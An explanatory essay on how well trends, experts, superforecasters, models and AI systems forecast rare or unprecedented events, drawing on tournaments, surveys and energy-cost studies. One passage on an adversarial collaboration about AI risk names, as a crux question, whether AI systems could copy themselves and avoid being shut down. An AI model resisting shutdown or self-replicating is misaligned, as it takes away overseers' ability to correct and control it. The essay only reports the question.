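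In an interview published on 29 November, however, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported the remark. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. But both statements could also be true. In the middle row of the table, machines contribute more with every doubling and progress would slow down without them, yet the pace stays constant. So AI may be contributing a lot even when the pace is steady, and a large contribution alone does not show that an explosion has begun. To tell which row applies, an observer would need to know how much research each gain took, including research done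 by AI.

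## How well do experts and skilled forecasters judge what has never happened?

Trends, comparisons and mechanism arguments all require some judgement, for example about where to put a threshold or which past cases to count. In expert elicitation, researchers ask people for their judgement directly, usually as a probability. Researchers have been scoring such probabilities for decades, but nearly all the questions have been about fairly ordinary events no more than a few years ahead.

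### Asking and combining

A good forecasting question should pass what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will Israel become a nuclear power?" fails because most observers think Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades, although it has never said so. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a better version, which asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion. Open Philanthropy found that vague wording often makes old long-range forecasts hard to score, and that even a precise forecast may be uncheckable if nobody collects the data any more.

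The answers forecasters are allowed to give also matter, especially for rare events. Tetlock's forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and he told them to round down to zero if zero was closer. About 65% of their answers were zero, and we can't tell which of those meant 4% and which meant one in a million.

People also misjudge risks over long periods. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add up the yearly chances and get 100%, while others give an answer close to 1%. Experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

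When the forecast is a quantity, researchers usually ask each expert for three values: a low value that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that has a 5% chance of being too low. The low and high values form a 90% range. The researchers then combine the experts' ranges, and averaging the ends can give a poor result. If one expert expects the sea to rise by 10 to 20 centimetres and another expects 80 to 90, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each possible rise keeps both views and gives a much wider range. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that forecasts made by averaging the ends failed a basic test of accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

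### Cooke's method of weighting experts

The simplest way to combine experts' judgments is to weight them equally. In the 1980s the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers when they reply, but the researchers already know them or will soon learn them.

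Cooke scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about nine of the true values should fall inside. A perfectly calibrated expert would have four or more fall outside about 1.3% of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000 times. Cooke's full test also checks how many true values fall above and below the expert's middle values. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones.

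An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a chosen cutoff get no weight. Accuracy scores vary so much that they usually determine the weights, and informativeness matters mainly between experts who are about equally accurate.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collects 49 studies that used the method, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level, but most panels had at least one or two who passed. In most studies the best expert's accuracy score was at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

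Cooke and colleagues used cross-validation to test whether the weights help with new questions. With ten test questions, they calculated the weights from eight and scored the combined forecast on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate on average, but their ranges were so much more informative that their score for accuracy and informativeness together was higher.

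The differences between experts also seem real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, whose scores could differ only by luck. The real experts' average accuracy beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if the real experts also differed only by luck.

Cooke has been involved in much of this testing, but the result doesn't depend on his choice of score. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025), which Cooke co-wrote, tried five measures of accuracy, and performance weights did better on four of them. The weights can be unstable, though. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one cross-validation run. For seven of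 those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions the researchers used.

A larger gap in the evidence is that cross-validation compares performance on one set of test questions with performance on another. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions they needed experts to answer. An expert who gives good ranges for a volcano's past eruptions will probably give good ranges for its next one, because the same processes cause both. But Beard and colleagues noted that no comparable test questions exist for unprecedented catastrophes.

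### Why judgement needs feedback

In 2009 Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust under two conditions. The subject must have regularities that people can learn, and the experts must have had long practice with prompt feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They predict rain every day and find out within hours whether they were right, and they are among the best calibrated professionals.

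Someone who forecasts nuclear war gets almost no feedback. If the true risk is 1% a year, the chance of a forty-year career passing without a nuclear war is 67%. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is 96%. A career without a nuclear war therefore favours the lower estimate by only 1.4 to 1, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Experts may still get feedback on parts of an unprecedented event. A virologist who has never seen a pandemic start in a laboratory may have investigated dozens of laboratory infections. But the virologist also has to judge how the parts fit together, and has had no practice at that. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a related problem, the difficulty of finding nearer events to serve as proxies for distant ones.

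### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the questions looked one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and on subjects such as changes of leader they had trouble beating a rule of predicting that past frequencies would continue. Accuracy also fell as forecasts extended further into the future.

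Tetlock and colleagues say it is an exaggeration to claim that the pundits did no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", a popular summary repeated by the Long Now Foundation. They add that the study had no data on forecasting beyond five years, so it did not show such forecasting to be futile.

Tetlock had, however, also asked some longer-range questions. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, he could score all of these answers.

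Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. At 10 and 25 years they also clearly beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, reports that, given a random pair of countries of which only one went nuclear within 25 years, specialists would have assigned that country the higher probability 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the horizon two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

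This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast political events 25 years ahead, but it is thin. Only three countries on the list changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had tested a device in 1974, and specialists already knew about the other two countries' weapons programmes. The researchers also rescored the forecasts with hypothetical outcomes and found that a single surprising event could have changed the conclusion. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

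### The skill of superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a large forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team won, largely by picking the most accurate of its thousands of volunteers and having them work together. Those it picked became known as superforecasters, and the name now covers anyone selected for high measured accuracy in such tournaments. Most of the questions resolved within a year, so that is how far ahead superforecasters have shown they can forecast well.

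Large crowds also do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

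The most direct attempt to connect short-term forecasting skill with judgments about unprecedented events ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about whether humanity would survive the century. In the original results, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts, even though the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

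By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, which the institute analysed in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
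| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results together provide little more evidence than one surprising result would, because the same general advance in language models lies behind them all. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

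Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on these two climate questions, as one would expect if they were simply more optimistic about technology in general.

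Across all 38 questions, experts and skilled forecasters were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. They also can't replace forecasters on human extinction, the question that prompted the tournament, because it has no trend to continue.

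The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate participants disagreed about the risks as much as everyone else did, so their accuracy gave no reason to favor a high estimate or a low one.

Short-term forecasting skill may still be useful for long-term questions despite this result. Thirty-eight questions, many of them closely related, may be too few to rank people who are all fairly good, and nobody yet knows which long-term forecasts are right. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether artificial general intelligence exists by then. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

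### What thousands of AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, was conducted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier.

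Respondents' dates depended heavily on the wording. Some gave a year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for a fixed year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that such changes of framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. The date by which machines would be able to do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks.

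Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption and consider only feasibility. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The respondents probably had no settled view about either date and formed one when they read the question, perhaps by picturing a chatbot for tasks and a surgeon for occupations.

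The 13-year shift is better evidence than the dates. Both rounds used the same wording, so wording can't explain the shift, and the date for occupations also moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT, which came out between the two rounds, is the obvious candidate for what changed researchers' minds. But a shift of 13 years in one year also suggests that the earlier opinion had little basis. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of this kind, so nobody's calibration can be checked against them.

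### A year of AI forecasts, graded

Forecasts about the next year are much easier to check. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from AI Digest, a website about AI, on where things would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI helped to grade the answers:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
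| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, and much better than those of 2022, which were made further in advance. The organisers also helped respondents by updating the reference scores a few weeks after the survey opened, with OpenAI's o3 model raising the starting score on FrontierMath to 24%.

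Forecasts of AI's effects outside the benchmarks were worse. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which the respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening. Revenue was almost double the median forecast. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. Epoch AI suggests that the respondents had less good data to extrapolate from for such effects.

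The respondents were mostly junior people in AI who expected very fast progress. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at everything by 2030. That half predicted the near future about as accurately as those who expected this to happen later. As in the 2022 tournament, people could agree closely about the near future, and predict it about equally well, while disagreeing about what would come afterwards.

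### The same panel, asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Unlike surveys that question different people each time, it can show whether individuals change their minds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers April and May 2026.

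Panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms excellent professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. In the second survey, assuming most panellists come to agree before 2100 that it exists, the median superforecaster expected that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

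The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

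That forecast was badly wrong on timing, though new models arrive in jumps and a single release can easily deliver most of a year's expected progress. The error is also useful feedback of the kind Kahneman and Klein had in mind. The panellists will get hundreds of such corrections about benchmarks before they get one about artificial general intelligence.

### Why debate did not close the gap

Without feedback, people who disagree might still learn from one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked to each other over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

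The worried group began with a median probability of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics began with a median of 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate explained little of even the worried group's small change. Six members of that group lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

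Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also largely agreed about whether the technology was possible. The median forecast in each was roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They roughly agreed about the very long run too, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of some severely bad outcome from AI within a thousand years and the worried group 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

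The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

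One reason the effect is so small is that consistent forecasters cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction. The institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it does not, the estimate must rise to 29.7%, so that the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, stays at 25%. This question was typical of the more informative ones, and its most likely result is that the participant moves slightly further from the sceptics.

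The deeper disagreement was about which kinds of argument to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from a different reference class, the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Both preferences are reasonable, and neither kind of argument has a track record on events like this one that could have settled the disagreement.

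The experiment had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show what experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had helped find the worried group. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that too little discussion alone explains the gap in the 2022 tournament.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems can now forecast too, and they can practise on far more questions than any person. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, takes some questions automatically from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI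 ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

The claim is based on a comparison with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute estimated statistically how the superforecasters would have done on them, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. "Indistinguishable" is also a weak result, since it means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy.

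Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's team and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal work. It also complained that many of the "market" questions were really about data, such as whether July would be the warmest on record. It suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they could see. An older model's forecasts had correlated 0.994 with those prices.

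Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the last point has some independent support. In a forum analysis, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None had clearly beaten the market price it received, and the two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. On these questions, neither people nor machines had shown that they could improve much on the market price.

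A comparison with current human forecasts gives a similar result to the institute's. Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. In the middle of 2025 the professionals were clearly ahead, by 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead has shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

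AI has therefore roughly caught up with skilled people on questions that resolve within weeks or months, earlier than many expected. The institute's panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark, and the median dates were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Faster practice on short questions will probably improve these systems further, but they get no such practice on events that have never happened, where they have as little feedback as everyone else.

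## Which kind of argument did better when several were tried on the same question?

Each kind of argument has its own record, but the records are hard to compare because they come from different questions. Ten of 17 early climate projections matched later temperatures, while experts using structured analogies picked the right outcome of a conflict 46% of the time. These figures don't show that physics is a better guide than analogy, because a climate model can't forecast a nurses' pay dispute. Brier scores are also hard to compare across questions. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says "2%" will score about 0.02, while a far more skilled forecaster in a rainy city will probably get a higher, and therefore worse, score. To learn which method is better, researchers have to try several on the same question and compare the forecasts with the outcome.

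### Experts and trend models on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Experts had given their forecasts in surveys between 2007 and 2016. The researchers produced the model-based forecasts by running four statistical models from various past years. Some of the models projected costs forward in time, and others used Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production.

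The models' 90% ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' 90% ranges did. The models' middle values were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies.

One likely reason is that the experts' ranges were too narrow. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. If a device ends up costing $60, for example, a model's range of $50 to $130 would include that cost, but an expert's more precise range of $80 to $100 would not. The models' ranges are based on how erratically costs have changed in the past, while an expert has to imagine how the forecast could go wrong.

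The comparison slightly favoured the models, because the experts had made their forecasts in advance, while the models' forecasts were produced after the outcomes were known. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, adds that the researchers warned against concluding that models are better in general. They had only six technologies, whose costs tend to move together, and they looked at most ten years ahead. The result fits the 2022 forecasting tournament, where simple trend rules matched the forecasters. But models need a cost record, so experts are often the only source of a forecast for a newly invented technology.

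### An error that both methods shared

Experts and models both underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, their middle forecasts of the 2019 cost were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural break, in which new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would not have helped, since the average of two forecasts that are too high is also too high. Agreement between methods is weak support for a forecast when both methods rely on the same past.

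This doesn't establish that forecasters are always too cautious. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five out of six independent ones would be too high 11% of the time, and these six were not independent. Other surveys give some support to the idea that forecasters are too cautious. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power became cheaper much faster than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts surveyed in 2020 forecast costs for 2050 that were half the earlier group's. Forecasts for batteries were even further off. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks pointed to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

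*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* recommends projecting the trend instead. The price of batteries has fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year. The paper combines these trends to forecast a price of $27 in 2050. But if both continued for 26 years, the price would fall to about 30 cents, so the forecast presumably allows for slower growth or a price floor. Although both trends fit the past data almost perfectly, someone still had to judge how far to extend them.

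Experts can also be too optimistic. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) gathered cost data on 206 geothermal power plants and estimated that costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of the world's total capacity, with a 90% range from 3% to 41%. One reason is that developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first. In 2024 the International Energy Agency, relying on expert elicitation, projected that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Even if geothermal costs fell as quickly as those of solar modules have, by 23% per doubling, an 80% fall would take about 70 times as much cumulative capacity. In the United States, where conditions are better, costs did fall by an estimated 18% per doubling, but that is still much too slow for an 80% fall by 2035.

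### Asking experts about traits instead of costs

Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024), in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, combined expert judgement with cost data to project the cost of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These machines are too new to have a useful cost record. Experts judged how complex each component's design was and how much engineers had to customise it. The researchers then assumed that each component's cost would fall as fast as the costs of mature technologies with similar traits had fallen.

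Suppose a machine costs $100, of which $60 pays for mass-produced fans and $40 for a chemical plant that workers build on site. If the fans get 20% cheaper with each doubling of production and the plant gets 5% cheaper, then after five doublings the fans cost $20 and the plant $31. The machine now costs about half as much, but most of that cost is the plant, so the total will fall more slowly with each further doubling, even though neither rate has changed.

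In this method, experts judge how complicated a machine is, which they probably know, and the rate of progress comes from the data. The traits can also serve as the supporting fact Norton asks for, because they give a reason to expect the new machine to behave like particular old ones. Sievert and colleagues checked the method against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind turbines and power plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors. Mueller and colleagues report that the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

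This is encouraging, but three technologies is a very small sample, and wide ranges overlap with the truth more easily than narrow ones. Anyone who rates the design of a solar panel today also knows how far its price has fallen, which may affect the rating. Two of the method's three inventors co-authored the geothermal study, so its positive assessment of the method is not independent.

The geothermal study is a harder test because it uses the method to make a real forecast. Eleven experts rated conventional plants and two newer designs, one that fractures hot rock and one that circulates fluid through sealed wells. On a scale from 1 to 3, conventional plants scored 2.0 for complexity, and the newer designs scored 2.5 and 2.4. The need for customisation hardly differed. Mueller and colleagues concluded that neither newer design is likely to get cheaper quickly worldwide. Many investors hope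 otherwise, and within a decade or two it should be clear whether the ratings were a good guide.

### One forecaster and two questions

A trend and a panel of experts also give competing forecasts for driverless taxis, which provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his forecasts for the institute's expert panel, whose results he also helps to write up. He expected the share to double every year and reach 2.2% in 2027. The median expert forecast was 7.3%, which would require tripling every year. Mayland suspected that the experts had thought too little about the regulations companies must deal with city by city.

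His other question had no such trend to continue. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, without help from AI. In August and September 2025 the panel forecast when AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Mayland's own figures were 2%, 40% and 80%. He reached them by combining several kinds of argument:

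| What Mayland considered | Kind of argument | Effect on his forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People had solved one of the seven problems, which were about 100 years old on average | Base rate | Lowered it |
| AI systems were improving on very hard mathematics tests | Benchmark trend | Unclear, since the prize problems require much longer thought |
| Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away | An insider's statement | Influenced it more than anything else |
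| The institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution | A rule of the contest | Cut the 2027 figure almost to zero |
| Very powerful AI might well exist by 2040 | Projection of AI progress in general | Raised the 2040 figure |

The base rate depends on when the count starts. Seven problems that have each been open for 100 years make 700 years of attempts with one success, which gives about a 4% chance that one of the remaining six will be solved within five years. Counting from 2000 gives one success in 25 years, or about an 18% chance within five years. The shorter count seems fairer, although Mayland preferred the longer one. The institute chose these problems because nobody had solved them, so the years before 2000 could not have contained a success. We can't learn much about AI from either count, because people had only just begun to use it for such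 problems.

Hassabis's statement was difficult to use because he knew about work that outsiders had not seen but also had a company to promote. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person", and concluded that the statement deserved a lot of weight. He was surprised that the other forecasters' figures for 2030 were so much lower, and thought some of them might never have heard the statement.

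The two-year rule was his most certain argument. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, somebody had to publish it by the end of 2025, only a few months after the panel answered. The experts' 10% forecast therefore looks much too high, and many of them had probably not read the rules.

### A proof without a prize

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a prize problem that tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations connected with the proof-checking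 program Lean endorsed it the next day.

The panel's question is still unresolved because it depends on the Clay Institute's recognition. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge posted the proof on his own website as code instead of writing a conventional paper, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports, so the two years have probably not begun. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute called the proof historic in December but said that a computer check was not enough and that mathematicians must also understand it. The panel's question also requires five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

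The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no. Mayland's 2% will then get a Brier score of 0.0004 and the experts' 10% will get 0.01, both excellent. If the question had asked only for a correct proof by the end of 2027, the same forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81, close to the worst possible. Forecasters would surely have answered that question differently, but nobody knows by how much.

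The answer for 2030 is less certain. Somebody would have to publish the proof in a suitable form by the end of 2028, and the institute would have to act soon after the two-year wait. Recognising the proof of the Poincaré conjecture took seven years, and the same delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof to late 2033 at the earliest. Unless another solution qualified first, Mayland's 40% would then score worse than the experts' 20%, even though AI helped with the proof in 2026 and he had been more confident of such a result than they were.

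Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) defines the event differently. It counts a solution only if an AI system works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof would probably not count even after publication, because Alpöge guided the search.

One case is weak evidence about which kind of argument is best. If the answer for 2030 is yes, that will favour Mayland's forecast over the experts' by only 2 to 1. Hassabis's statement was a better guide than the base rate here, since the Riemann proof came about five months after his date, though from another company. But company leaders make many such statements, and people tend to remember the ones that come true.

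The case shows that a forecast can be right about a contest and wrong about the achievement behind it, or the other way round. A low figure from the panel could mean that an expert doubted AI's ability or expected the institute to be slow. Asking separately about a correct proof and about official recognition would have distinguished these beliefs. Researchers could then have learned something in November 2026 about the experts' view of AI, without waiting for a committee.

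### Why every method weakens for rare events

The methods might still have strengths that make up for one another's weaknesses. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, looked for such strengths in seven forecasting methods and in scenario planning, which prepares for several possible futures without assigning probabilities. They identified six causes of poorly calibrated forecasts: too few similar cases, cases that are outdated or not extreme enough, an unsuitable statistical model, mistaken beliefs about causes, biases in human judgement, and "frame blindness", which means looking at a problem in only one habitual way. Every method is vulnerable to at least some of these:

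| Method | Main advantage | Why it weakens for rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting | Uses all the data, without distortions of memory | The data contain few extreme cases or none |
| Expert judgement | Can work with few similar cases | Experts get no feedback to learn from |
| Dividing an event into steps | Each step is easier to estimate | The steps may follow a mistaken view of the causes |
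| Structured analogies | Make good use of a few cases | They draw attention to what has already happened |
| Adjusting a statistical forecast by judgement | Allows for known special circumstances | People see special circumstances in random variation |
| Delphi panels, which revise anonymous estimates over several rounds | Members can correct one another's reasoning | Most panels exchange only numbers |
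| Prediction markets | React quickly to news | Traders may share the same popular but wrong theory |
| Scenario planning | Makes people think beyond past cases | A detailed story can seem more likely than it is |

Statistical methods may fail even with plenty of data, because most of the data describe ordinary conditions. Financial models often use a normal distribution for share prices, under which the crash of October 1987 was 20 standard deviations from the average and should practically never have happened. Statisticians can instead fit a model to extreme events alone, but they have to decide what counts as extreme. A city that studies only its ten worst floods has very little data, but if it includes the worst hundred, many will be ordinary floods that provide little evidence about a record one.

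Experts can learn to agree with one another without becoming more accurate. Insurance companies train junior underwriters by comparing their judgements with those of senior colleagues. A bad decision may not become apparent until 20 years into a 25-year policy, so the senior colleagues have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In one study, experienced underwriters did not do much better than members of the public, even though the researchers had tried to make the tasks realistic.

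Dividing a rare event into steps helps when the steps are common enough to have their own records. But people find it hard to combine the steps' probabilities in their heads. If each of 100 parts of a machine has a 90% chance of working, and the parts are independent, the chance that they all work is about 1 in 38,000. People tend to give a much higher figure because they start from the 90% and adjust it too little. Multiplying the probabilities corrects this mistake, but it doesn't show whether a step was left out.

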